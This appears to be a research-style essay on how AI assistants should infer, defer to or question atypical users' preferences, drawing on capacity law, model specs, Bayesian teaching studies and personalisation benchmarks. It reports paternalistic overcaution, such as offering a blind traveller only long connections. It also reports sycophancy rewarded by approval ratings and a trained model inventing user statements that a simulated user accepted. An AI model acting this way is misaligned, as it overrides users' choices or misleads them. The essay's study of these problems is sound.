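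The code gives the example of Mr Garvey, a 40-year-old with a history of mental health problems who wants to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and travel round Scotland for six months. His nurse worries that he will miss treatment. They talk it through, and he understands the risk but thinks the break will do him good. The nurse may still think the trip is unwise, but that is no reason to conclude that he lacks capacity.

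The Court of Protection applied the same reasoning in a much more serious case, *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015). A woman whose kidneys had failed after an overdose refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her, partly because she felt she had lost her "sparkle". Many people would have found her reasons shallow. The judge held that the hospital had not shown she lacked capacity, so she was free to refuse.

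The "out of character" trigger is the most useful idea here for an atypical user, because it compares a decision with the person's own past. Under that test, the traveller's tenth long flight needs no inquiry, but a sudden run of short ones might. The "obviously irrational" trigger is more dangerous, because assessors can easily call a choice irrational when it's just one they wouldn't make themselves.

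An assistant can't assess capacity, because it can't examine anybody, often doesn't know who is typing, and has no legal authority to make the finding. It therefore never reaches the stage at which the Act lets one person decide for another in their best interests. It can still follow the Act's presumption of capacity, its duty to help people understand before doubting that they can, and its preference for the less restrictive step. If the saver suddenly asks it to send the whole deposit to a stranger at three in the morning, both triggers apply. The assistant should pause before sending the money, describe how such frauds work, ask whether anyone is pressing for the payment, and point the saver to the bank's fraud line.

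A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 found that care staff widely misunderstood the presumption of capacity and sometimes used it to justify leaving vulnerable adults exposed to harm. The committee also said that a culture of paternalism and risk aversion had kept the Act from taking hold.

### The dignity of risk

Disability advocates call what that culture takes away the "dignity of risk". Robert Perske, who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, introduced the term in a 1972 article after visiting services in Scandinavia. There he saw people work, travel and form relationships, with the ordinary risks these involve. Carers elsewhere removed those risks out of kindness, and so told people that they were not capable of an ordinary life. Perske called the result "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

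People learn to judge risks partly by taking them, and a person allowed to make only safe choices has less freedom than other adults. The argument doesn't treat danger as good in itself, and it requires others to support the person, since leaving somebody to manage alone and calling it dignity would be neglect.

A well-meaning assistant can easily be paternalistic. Suppose a blind traveller asks for a 50-minute connection, and the assistant, having inferred the disability from old emails, offers only connections of two hours or more. The traveller loses an option that the assistant would have shown to anyone else, even if the average passenger with sight loss might prefer the longer wait. The assistant could instead offer the 50-minute connection, say how far apart the gates are and how to book assistance, and let the traveller decide. Missing the connection would not by itself show that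 the assistant should have refused to book it.

### Deference or friction

These arguments don't settle the practical dispute over what an assistant should do when a user's decision looks bad for that user. The assistant can carry out the decision, or it can add *friction*, an extra step, such as a warning, a second confirmation or a day's delay, that slows the decision down but leaves it to the user.

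Mill's arguments and the dignity of risk support deferring to the user, and so does the scale of AI. An overprotective doctor affects only their own patients, whereas a model with hundreds of millions of users applies the same expectations to all of them. Even a slight bias towards the usual choice could therefore make people's lives more alike, with the greatest effect on those with unusual tastes.

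The best reply is that a click may not reflect the person's own choice. Someone designed the list that the traveller clicked on, perhaps to sell the flight at the top. The saver may be ordering dinner at eleven at night through an app that makes ordering easy and checking the balance slow. An assistant that adds nothing leaves those influences in place. As the Lords committee found, people can also say they are respecting a choice when they are not paying attention.

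The case for friction is that it can help people who are making a mistake while barely troubling those who aren't. Colin Camerer and colleagues put this into a formula in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). Leaving out the effect on companies' profits, it is

net benefit = p × B − (1 − p) × C − I

where p is the share of people making a mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the burden on each of the others, and I is the expense of running the measure. Suppose a reminder costs nothing to run, is worth 1 to somebody it saves from a mistake and takes 0.05 from everybody else. If the saver would withdraw 30% of the dinner orders on seeing the month's total, the reminder has a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.035 = 0.265. For a traveller who has just chosen a third long flight, the earlier figures put the chance of a mistake at 2.5%, and a reminder does slightly more harm than good, at −0.024.

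A defender of deference can object that the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. If the assistant adds friction whenever a choice is unusual, atypical users bear nearly all of the burden, whereas friction on every non-refundable purchase burdens everyone equally, though most of them don't need it. When the friction is repeated, users may also learn to confirm everything without reading, or give up a choice they meant to make because they are tired of defending it. By then the friction has become pressure, and a series of polite reminders can amount to hard paternalism.

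The two sides disagree more about repeated warnings than about the first one. Friction is easiest to defend when it gives users a fact or some time they lacked, and harder to defend once they have used it. The assistant therefore needs to mention the shorter flight to the traveller only once. It can tell the saver the total again next month, because the total will have changed, or as often as the saver has asked.

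An assistant's warnings are also more useful when it knows the user's situation. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for developers to include in their instructions to models. The text describes the AI as a caring adviser rather than a decision-maker, and one that will often need to ask about someone's circumstances before giving advice. Forethought warns that this has to be balanced against the risk of annoying people or pushing an agenda. In the saver's case, asking about the kitchen might make the lecture on home cooking unnecessary.

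### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to publish their own answers in documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Microsoft released a draft in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page code about keeping humans in control, meant to guide the company's models from 2027. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company asked for comments on the draft.

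The principle of human control mainly protects a traveller's ability to give the assistant commands, such as to stop or change a booking. It gives less guidance on what to book when the traveller has given no instruction and the assistant must infer what they want. It may even count against acting on a correct inference, because the user no longer controls a decision that the assistant makes unasked.

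Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, moving away from a simple list of rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what a user wants from a particular request, the deeper goal behind it, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs, but not necessarily fix them.

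If Claude disagrees with how a user wants something done, Anthropic wants it to raise the concern and then do it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. That test is close to Dworkin's account of autonomy and has the same difficulty that Infante and colleagues raised, since a person's reflections may not produce a single answer.

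OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on how far a model may go beyond what a user has said. Its *Model Spec* (2025) tells the model to assume by default that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. Instructions, including implicit ones, override this assumption. OpenAI also made as many rules as possible into guidelines, which a user's history or other context can override without an explicit request. One reason it gives is to avoid paternalism.

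One of its examples resembles the traveller's case. A user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and the words "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and asks for corrections. Preferring non-stop flights is an ordinary expectation, but if the user's history showed that they had chosen longer flights several times at the same fare, the rule about context would be a reason not to assume it.

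OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that implicit cues may change a model's tone and style, but only an explicit request from the user may change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. A model can therefore infer from past chats that the saver likes short, cheerful answers, but it may not infer that the saver wants it to play down an empty savings account.

The 2025 rules are close to Mill's view of disagreement. The model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. It must also stay within the tasks the user has agreed to, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. In another example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. This is very mild friction, because the user can decline the offer.

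OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the new version around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" covers how the model should use conversations and memories to infer what people want.

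It also adds defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, which could conflict for an atypical user. A norm about how to address a colleague protects the colleague, but one about how long a holiday flight should take protects nobody and would be custom in the sense Mill objected to.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several reasons already support the answers in many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The saver would be a harder example, because the savings goal and the dinner order both come from the same user.

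## Training a model to learn from the individual

A rule that a user's history should override general assumptions helps only if the model can interpret that history. Most models could not do this in the flight-booking game. In a 2026 *Nature Communications* study, Qiu and colleagues measured how badly the models did, then closed most of the gap for a small model with about an hour of extra training.

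Their 624 simulated users cover every combination of weights except complete indifference, and each always picks the flight that scores highest for them. The researchers prompted the model to work out the user's preferences, to use its best judgement if unsure, and not to say that it needs more information. After each round, they also tested the model without feedback on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

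The researchers compared the models with a small program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. After each choice a user makes, the program rules out the sets of preference weights that don't fit the choice and recommends flights using the average of the rest. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was right 37% of the time after one round and still 37% after five. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. The best untrained model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 58%. The task is hard for people too. When 720 participants played the assistant, their accuracy rose from 39% to 47%, and some seem to have resorted to recommending the cheapest flight.

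Gemma did no better when it reasoned step by step, read the flights as plain numbers or had 30 rounds instead of five. Even when Qiu and colleagues gave it the exact program's estimate of the user's preferences, it recommended the right flight only 38% of the time, so it had trouble both inferring preferences and applying them. Its estimates of the user's preferences were also more accurate than its recommendations suggested. When the researchers asked it to rate those preferences from 1 to 5 and put the ratings into the scoring formula, the formula picked the right flight 48% of the time.

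### The penalty for being unusual

Qiu and colleagues suspected that a user who prefers longer flights would be harder for a model to learn about than one who prefers shorter ones. To test this, they prompted Gemma to predict a user's preferences before it had seen any choices, measured how far each simulated user was from that prediction, and fitted a straight line relating this distance to final accuracy. For untrained Gemma, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance (a slope of −10.46). The distances ran from 0 to about 2, so the fitted accuracy was roughly 20 points lower for the most unexpected users than for the most expected ones.

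In one example, a user's preferences were far from Gemma's prior. Both Gemma and the exact program did badly at first. The program came close to the user's preferences after a few rounds, but Gemma kept giving high probability to preferences that contradicted the choices it had seen.

After Gemma had trained on the exact program's recommendations, its slope was 1.48, close to the program's own 1.01, and it no longer did worse with users it didn't expect. However, the researchers measured each model's distances from its own prior, which training may have changed. The result therefore doesn't show how much the model improved for the particular users whom the untrained model had served worst.

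Those users also didn't necessarily have strange tastes. Gemma's stated expectation was mostly "no preference", with a moderate preference for fewer stops. Gemini 1.5 Pro's expectation of cheap, short and early flights was more ordinary, but Qiu and colleagues didn't train that model.

### Why guesses taught more than answers

The researchers call their method *Bayesian teaching*. For each simulated user, they generated ten conversations in which the exact program played the assistant, for a total of 6,240. They then trained the language model to predict the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose.

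Bayesian teaching led to higher overall accuracy than training on correct answers, with 76% versus 61% for Gemma, 75% versus 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 68% versus 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on correct answers still removed the penalty for unexpected users, with a slope of 0.58 that was not significantly different from zero.

The traveller's case suggests why. Of 1,000 travellers, 140 pick a long flight at their first booking. Training on correct answers gives a model 140 identical histories, 45 followed by "long" and 95 by "short", with nothing to explain the difference. A Bayesian teacher recommends the short flight in all 140 cases, and always recommends the long one after a traveller makes a second long choice. With enough data, a model could learn the same rule from the proportions of correct answers, but the teacher's guesses are less noisy. Noise may not be the whole explanation,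 since Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding more training examples.

The program's mistakes were useful because they were reasonable given what it had seen. When 40% of the correct answers were replaced with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%, which ruled out the idea that mistakes in the training data are useful in themselves.

Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. Before this training, Gemma was no more accurate after an informative choice, such as one between flights that differ in a single feature, than after an uninformative one. The trained model was more accurate after informative choices.

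### The teacher's assumptions

A Bayesian teacher needs a prior, and the student learns from guesses that depend on it. Gemma reached 76% when the prior made all users equally likely, 71% when it matched Gemma's own expectations, and 66% when it was the opposite of them. All three results are far above 37%, so the method doesn't depend on having the right prior. But the equal prior had an advantage in this test because the simulated users were spread equally.

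When 500 people chose flights for themselves, the untrained models did well from the start because most people wanted predictable things such as low prices, but only the trained models improved with more rounds. Qiu and colleagues also ran a version in which every tested choice followed from the participant's stated preferences. In that version, untrained Gemma was the most accurate at first but got worse as it saw more choices, and the model trained with Bayesian teaching ended up ahead. A designer would want the untrained model's first guess and the trained model's ability to learn, and training with a teacher that has a realistic prior might provide both.

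The teacher also assumes that users never choose by mistake, so a single mistaken choice can make it permanently rule out the user's real preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that making one of a user's choices random reduced the program's accuracy from 81% to 68%, and making three random reduced it to 42%.

When simulated users picked the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, the trained Gemma model was more accurate than the exact program it had learned from. This is useful because the 500 participants' choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. But the training conversations contained no such mistakes, so the model's tolerance for them is a side effect, and designers can't assume that it gives a mistake the right weight.

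The training also helped with tasks the model hadn't practised. The table gives Gemma's accuracy after five rounds. The shopping task used real product listings, and users wanted things such as a machine-washable shirt in a particular size.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers about flights | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses about flights | 76% | 66% | 73% |
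| Direct training on shopping | – | – | 84% |

All of the trained models are small and date from 2024. Qiu and colleagues didn't train larger ones because of the computing power required. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the same trained models in October 2026. A month later, *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) extended the approach to questions but again used Llama 3.1 8B. How much current models would gain from Bayesian teaching is therefore an open question.

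### Whether the trained models act on beliefs

A model could copy a Bayesian program's recommendations without forming a similar estimate of the user's preferences, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal representations of the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained with Bayesian teaching made the same recommendation as the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Probes could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, and the estimate was closer to the program's in the version trained with Bayesian teaching.

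To test whether the models use these estimates, the researchers tried to change them. They averaged a model's internal activity over 500 conversations in which the program was most confident that the user liked, say, long flights, then blended that average into the model's activity in new conversations. A model that uses its estimates should switch its recommendation exactly when the program would. A model that never switches scores 50% on this test. The version with Bayesian teaching scored 77% and the other version 52%. Blending in a random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect.

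This comparison somewhat favours the model with Bayesian teaching, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose where to intervene by experimenting on that model. In a second test without this problem, they put the preferences that the probes had read from each model into the exact scoring formula. For the model with Bayesian teaching, agreement with the program rose only from 84% to 86%, so it was already making nearly full use of the preferences it had inferred. For the other model, which was trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had inferred things about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect.

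After Bayesian teaching, the model was more confident than the program it learned from. It gave its top choice of flight an average probability of 74%, compared with the program's 46%. The training data contained only the program's top recommendation, which is the same whether the program gave that flight a very high probability or one only slightly higher than the others. The model's confidence only roughly tracked the program's. An assistant that used this confidence to decide when to ask the user would ask too rarely.

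### Arbitrary labels

An older method, symbol tuning, trains models to rely on examples instead of instructions or the meaning of labels. Google researchers had found in 2023 that instruction tuning made models worse at following examples with swapped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse this in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They removed the instructions from 22 collections of classification tasks and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", so the model could work out the task only from the examples.

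This training included no swapped labels, yet it improved performance on them by 26.5 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 34 points for one with 540 billion. But the models had scored far below chance before the training, and their average afterward was still not significantly better than guessing. They had mostly stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings but had not reliably learned the new ones.

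The smallest model also got worse at tasks with ordinary labels and clear instructions. Its accuracy on them fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training may have overridden the small model's prior knowledge. An assistant with the same problem might correctly learn that the traveller prefers long flights, but misjudge users with ordinary preferences.

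### Many invented users

Symbol tuning teaches a model to attend to examples, but not to individual people. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on more than a million preferences of simulated users. Each training example shows several choices one user made between pairs of answers, then a new question with two more answers. Training makes the model more likely to give the answer this user prefers and less likely to give the other. A parent planning a trip to Mexico might prefer a family-friendly resort to Cancun's nightlife, and another user might prefer the reverse, so the model can do well only by using the earlier choices.

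In a further version, the model first writes a description of the user from those choices and then uses it to answer. The researchers trained the model to favour descriptions close to the true one. A language model judge compared the personalised answers with the untrained model's on general questions from 1,500 simulated users. It preferred the personalised answers 82.6% of the time without the description step and 90.3% with it. When an untrained model was given the true description, the judge preferred its answers 90.9% of the time. In a study with 50 real people, participants preferred the personalised answers 68% of the time.

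These results are limited in what they show about atypical users because of how Singh and colleagues built their users. They started from age, gender and location, and one early sketch is a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals and traditional dress. A model can earn reward on such users by learning stereotypes. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, and filtered out preferences that changed when the two answers were swapped. Both steps make the data easier to learn from, but the first probably removes some of the most unusual users, and the second some of the inconsistency that real people show.

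Training on people who clearly disagree avoids some of this. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 famous people with opposing views on subjects such as diet and politics. Training with a description of each person's preferences helped most on questions where those preferences clashed. Getting the description was the weak point. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, wrote descriptions from samples of each person's preferred answers, but they overlapped almost as much with the reference description of a random person in the set as with that of the right person.

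### Learning to ask

In all of these methods, the model has to work with whatever choices it receives. Li, Chang and Garcia trained a model to seek evidence as well. In one of their tasks, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films. The model asks the user up to ten times to compare two familiar films, then recommends one of 40 new ones. The model learned from a Bayesian program that asks the question expected to be most informative. It learned to copy the program's questions and, before each one, to write down the program's estimate of the user's weights.

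On a scale where 100 is the user's favourite film, the model's score rose from 50.4 to 90.0, close to the teacher's 92.9. The trained model recommended the user's favourite film 34.5% of the time with written estimates but only 8.5% without them. It did about half as well, at 17.6%, when its teacher had asked random questions.

This skill didn't carry over to other tasks. When Li and colleagues trained the model on two of three tasks (films, word guessing and working out hidden circuits) and tested it on the third, it did no better than an untrained model. Qiu and colleagues' model did apply what it learned about flights to shopping, but both of those tasks involve inferring preferences from choices, whereas films and circuits have little in common. The film task also has a fixed limit of ten questions and no penalty for asking them, so the model learned what to ask but not when to stop asking.

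Another approach leaves the language model unchanged. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate program with about 12,000 parameters on the complete preferences of other users. The program learns which preferences tend to go together, such as detailed explanations and worked examples. It then asks a new user five questions, predicts the user's other preferences and passes the whole profile to a language model. The model's answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions itself.

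The program also adapted better to individuals. When two users gave different answers to the same question, its next question differed 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the competing model. But it infers preferences it hasn't asked about from patterns among other users. If most people who want detail also like worked examples, a user who wants detail but hates worked examples will get them anyway unless one of the five questions covers them. Bose and colleagues also left out preferences held by fewer than three users, so their results don't cover the rarest ones.

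### What each training signal rewards

These methods define success differently, and a model will learn whatever raises its score. Approval ratings measure whether the user likes a reply, so they can reward sycophancy. If the traveller is wrong about where the seven-hour flight lands, agreeing may earn a higher rating than correcting the mistake, because the traveller gives the rating before finding out. Asking for the rating after the trip would help, at least with errors the traveller notices.

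Training on many people's preferences can teach a model to favour the most common choice. Singh and colleagues describe the standard approach, which fits a single reward function to the whole population's choices, using the noisily rational formula with β at 1. In the earlier example, 860 of 1,000 travellers pick the short flight at their first booking, so the best-fitting reward for that flight is higher by ln(860/140), or about 1.8. Because this difference is the same for every user, a model that maximises the reward will recommend short flights to all 1,000 travellers, including the 50 who dislike them. Singh and colleagues include each user's earlier choices in the input, which allows the reward to differ between users.

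Even then, atypical users have little effect on an average score. A model that always books short flights is right for 950 of the 1,000 travellers, so learning to recognise the other 50 can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points. The fine-tuning on PersonaMem-v2 had this weakness. In Qiu and colleagues' training data, people who like long flights are as common as people who like short ones, so ignoring the first group lowers the score much more.

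Training on data that contains only answers never rewards a model for asking a question. The flight study's prompt forbids the model to ask for more information, and none of its training conversations contains such a request. Reflection-DPO avoided this problem by adding questions to its training examples.

Reinforcement learning with a simulated user can reward a model for asking questions, but it also rewards any trick that works on the simulator. When Bose and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user who elaborated on each answer, the model began to refer to earlier statements the user had never made, and the simulator accepted them. A real traveller might object to an invented preference or fail to notice it.

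### A proposed training mix

No single signal covers deferring, asking and overriding. The mix described here is an untested proposal that combines parts of the methods above.

It would use a Bayesian teacher with a realistic prior, and the noisily rational model instead of assuming that nobody makes mistakes. The teacher could also ask questions, using the value-of-information rule. The table shows what it might teach in the traveller's case, using the probabilities and losses from the earlier examples.

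| What the model sees | What the teacher does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier bookings | Books the short flight | It is right 95% of the time, and an answer is worth only 0.05 |
| One long flight at equal fares | Asks | The chance that the traveller likes long flights is 32%, and an answer is worth 0.32 |
| Three long flights | Books the long flight | The chance is 97.5%, and an answer is worth 0.025 |
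| Three long flights, then an order for a short one | Asks | There is still an 81% chance that the traveller likes long flights |
| Three long work trips, then a holiday | Asks | An employer's rule may explain the record equally well |
| A choice that rests on a mistake about the airport | Gives the right airport and lets the traveller choose | The mistake concerns a fact |
| Two past deletions of photographs, and nobody available to answer | Archives the photographs | Deleting them needs a chance of about 98%, and the chance is 81% |
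| A long flight chosen after the traveller has compared both durations | Books it without further comment | The traveller has already had the information |

With a Bayesian teacher, designers can include many atypical users in the training data without distorting what the model learns. The teacher's recommendation depends only on the user's history and the prior, so the data can include thousands of people who like long flights while the prior still puts them at 5% of travellers. Training on correct answers doesn't allow this. If half of the users in the data liked long flights, 90% of those who chose one long flight would really like them, compared with 32% under the 5% prior, and the model would learn to defer after a single choice.

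The model should also write down the evidence and its estimate before acting. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, training Gemma on the program's estimates as well as its recommendations raised its accuracy slightly, from 76% to 78%. Li and colleagues' results suggest the benefit is larger when the decision takes more calculation. The written estimate should include a probability, because training Gemma to copy only the top recommendation left it overconfident. The ability to ask questions didn't transfer between unrelated tasks, so the training data would need to cover emails, recipes and code as well as flights.

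The main risk is that the model learns to treat every odd choice as a real preference, even when it is a mistake. In a training set full of unusual people, following an unusual choice is usually right, and "follow whatever looks odd" is an easier rule to learn than weighing the evidence. Suppose a model learned to book long flights for all 140 travellers who had chosen one once. It would be wrong about 95 of them, whereas a model that ignored the choice would be wrong about 45.

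Training should include matched examples, so that a model earns less reward for treating every odd choice the same way. Two simulated users could make the same odd choice, one from a settled taste and the other by tapping within a second of the list loading, and the right response to each would differ. Some simulated users should forward a colleague's itinerary, answer the assistant's question carelessly or refuse to answer it.

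Designers would still have to decide how often the simulated users slip. The 500 participants in the flight study departed from their stated preferences 40% of the time, but some of those choices may reflect tastes that a five-point scale couldn't capture. If every simulated user slipped at the same rate, the model would probably learn to assume that rate for everyone. Varying the rate between users would encourage the model to estimate from each person's record how much to trust a single choice.

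## Testing whether an assistant strikes the right balance

Developers need a test to tell whether such training has worked, and average accuracy hides the problem here just as it does in training. Always booking short flights is right for 95% of the 1,000 travellers. An assistant that has seen two bookings by each traveller and copies the latest one is right only 90% of the time, so it scores lower than an assistant that has learned nothing about anyone. An assistant that applies Bayes' rule to the two bookings is right 98% of the time. That is only three points better than always booking short flights, even though it books correctly for 81% of the 50 people who like long flights, up from none.

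Testing equal numbers of both kinds of traveller creates a different problem. An assistant that always books the short flight then scores 50%, as it should. But one that copies the latest choice and one that applies Bayes' rule with the realistic 5% prior both score 90%, so an assistant no longer gains anything by doubting a single odd choice. Evaluators have to report results separately for each group, along with how common each group is.

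### What a test has to vary

It helps to check whether a crude rule could pass the test. If every simulated user wants the usual thing, an assistant can pass by always following the norm, so the test must vary how far users' preferences are from the prior. PersonaMem-v2 does this using stereotypes, and Qiu and colleagues did it using measured distances.

The test must also vary the amount and consistency of the evidence about each user. An assistant can pass by copying past choices if every user has a long, consistent record, or by always asking if no user has any record. Some users should have mixed records, such as two long flights and a short one.

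The test cases also have to vary in their stakes and in how much a question would burden the user, since both affect when the assistant should ask. The score must include that burden, or an assistant can do well by asking everybody about everything.

### Assuming too much and asking too much

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, published in October 2026, comes with a benchmark that varies the evidence about a user's preference. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence conflicts with it. One simulated user, a university events organiser, normally books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she writes that they "might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." A good assistant asks whether to stay with three stars or look one step higher.

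The benchmark has 250 simulated users and 25,006 turns of conversation in five languages. To decide which replies were acceptable, the researchers had people choose between replies in 500 dialogues. People favoured acting on a preference in 90.4% of choices when it was established, and favoured asking, checking or offering options in 82% when it was uncertain. The benchmark labels the ways a reply can fail. Overreach means basing a reply on an assumption about the user without saying so, over-probing means asking about something already settled, and failure to probe means not asking when the preference is still unclear.

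The low rate of acceptable replies mentioned earlier, an average of 36.9% across eight models, was for uncertain preferences, compared with 83.1% for established preferences and 47.9% for revised ones. GPT-5.4 did best on uncertain and revised preferences, with 62% and 68%. Annotators found that the most common error under uncertainty was failure to probe, at 38.8%, and the most common after a revision was acting on the old preference. Putting worked examples in the prompt improved replies about revised preferences by 4.7 points but worsened those about established ones by 3.4, so the examples mostly made the models more cautious in all cases.

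An assistant that always checked with the user would be right in two of the three states, for an average of 67%. Only GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 73%, so the scores for each state are more informative than the average.

The benchmark also applies its own norm to every user. In the uncertain dialogues, it counts acting at once as an error, although 8.5% of people's choices favoured doing so. Checking an established preference counts as an error too, even before an expensive purchase. Because the benchmark doesn't record which preferences are unusual, it can't show whether models overreach more with atypical users.

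### Preferences missing from the record

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on simulated users with no history. The researchers took problems from ten existing benchmarks, from competition mathematics to social situations, and gave each user hidden preferences about the answer, such as less jargon or more reassurance. A model could question the user for up to five turns. They then compared its final answer with a generic one and with one it wrote after seeing the user's full list of preferences. A score of 0 means the answer suited the user no better than the generic one, and 100 means it suited the user as well as the one written with the list.

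The score was below zero in 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a benchmark, so in those cases the model would have done better to rely on its general expectations. The best pairing, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, reached 40.3. Models asked about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to suit users better. But forcing them to ask a fixed number of questions made results worse in mathematics and science.

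Adapting to the user also made answers less accurate. Generic answers were correct 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% when models had the list and 60.1% when they had to ask. A test of personalisation therefore also needs to check that the answers are still correct.

*PREFDISCO* covers how users like things explained, not what they choose. Its users answer every question accurately, and questions carry no penalty within the five-turn limit, so an assistant has no incentive to skip minor ones.

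In *ACCORD* (2026), preferences can surface or change during the task. An agent shops among 1.2 million products, or makes two to four travel bookings, for a user played by GPT-5.1. The user leaves some firm preferences unmentioned and is flexible about others. Some preferences are impossible to satisfy, such as one for a colour that is out of stock, and the agent has to discover this and agree on an alternative with the user. Others form only when the user learns something. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The traveller may start to want the eleven-hour flight after learning that it stops in a friend's city.

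Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of five models, but it satisfied every preference in only 26% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The table shows its score for each kind of preference, where a score of 1 means full satisfaction.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with an acceptable alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
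| Formed during the task | 0.23 | 0.65 |

When a user forms a preference during the task, the agent can't learn it from records of past choices or by asking about it directly. The agent has to show the user more than they asked for, which conflicts with the usual advice to be brief.

Prompting the agents to consider their uncertainty before each step made little difference to the stronger models and made the weaker ones perform worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from completing every travel task to completing 57% of them because it used up its 20 allowed exchanges on questions. Questions don't affect the score below that limit, and the benchmark doesn't measure the user's frustration. Its users also never choose anything by mistake, so it doesn't test whether an agent can detect slips.

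### Stated values that most people don't share

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, using 500 single messages from simulated users for each behaviour. In the tests for one behaviour, avoiding value manipulation, the user states a highly unconventional value and must choose between it and a conventional benefit. For example, someone who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to give up money for one. The model scores well if it accepts the value and helps accordingly, and badly if it steers the user towards the money.

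The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models did best, with 56.2%. Anthropic's models scored 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best overall across the six behaviours. Sturgeon and colleagues chose unusual but harmless values so that safety rules wouldn't affect the results, which makes this the closest of these tests to the traveller's situation. But the user states the value, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and an assistant that obeyed every instruction would get full marks.

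In the part of the test on clarifying questions, every message lacks crucial information, and a model loses four of ten points if its questions miss the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10%. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the message, even a request to act as a helpful assistant. Because a question is always appropriate here, this part of the test can't show whether a model asks too often.

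### Updating or giving in

When a model changes its answer after hearing a user's opinion, it may be sycophantic, or it may be reasonably treating the opinion as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two with Bayes' rule. They ask a model how probable a claim is, how probable a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true or false, and how probable the claim is given the evidence. The earlier answers determine what the last one should be. They then repeat the last question, adding that either a third person or the user believes the claim. If the answer changes more when the believer is the user, the extra change counts as sycophancy.

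Researchers compared how far a user's opinion and a third person's opinion moved the answers of six mostly small models. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a culture would accept it. The user's opinion moved every model further. The extra shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, and by about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

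Averages were also misleading here. When GPT-4o-mini had already overreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion increased its error by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had underreacted, the opinion happened to push it closer to the correct answer, reducing its error by 0.104. These effects largely cancelled out, so its overall error hardly changed.

"I like long flights" should change the assistant's estimate of a traveller's tastes more than "Sam thinks I like long flights", because travellers know their own tastes better than anyone else does. *BASIL* would count that difference as sycophancy, so its comparison with a third person doesn't work for questions of taste.

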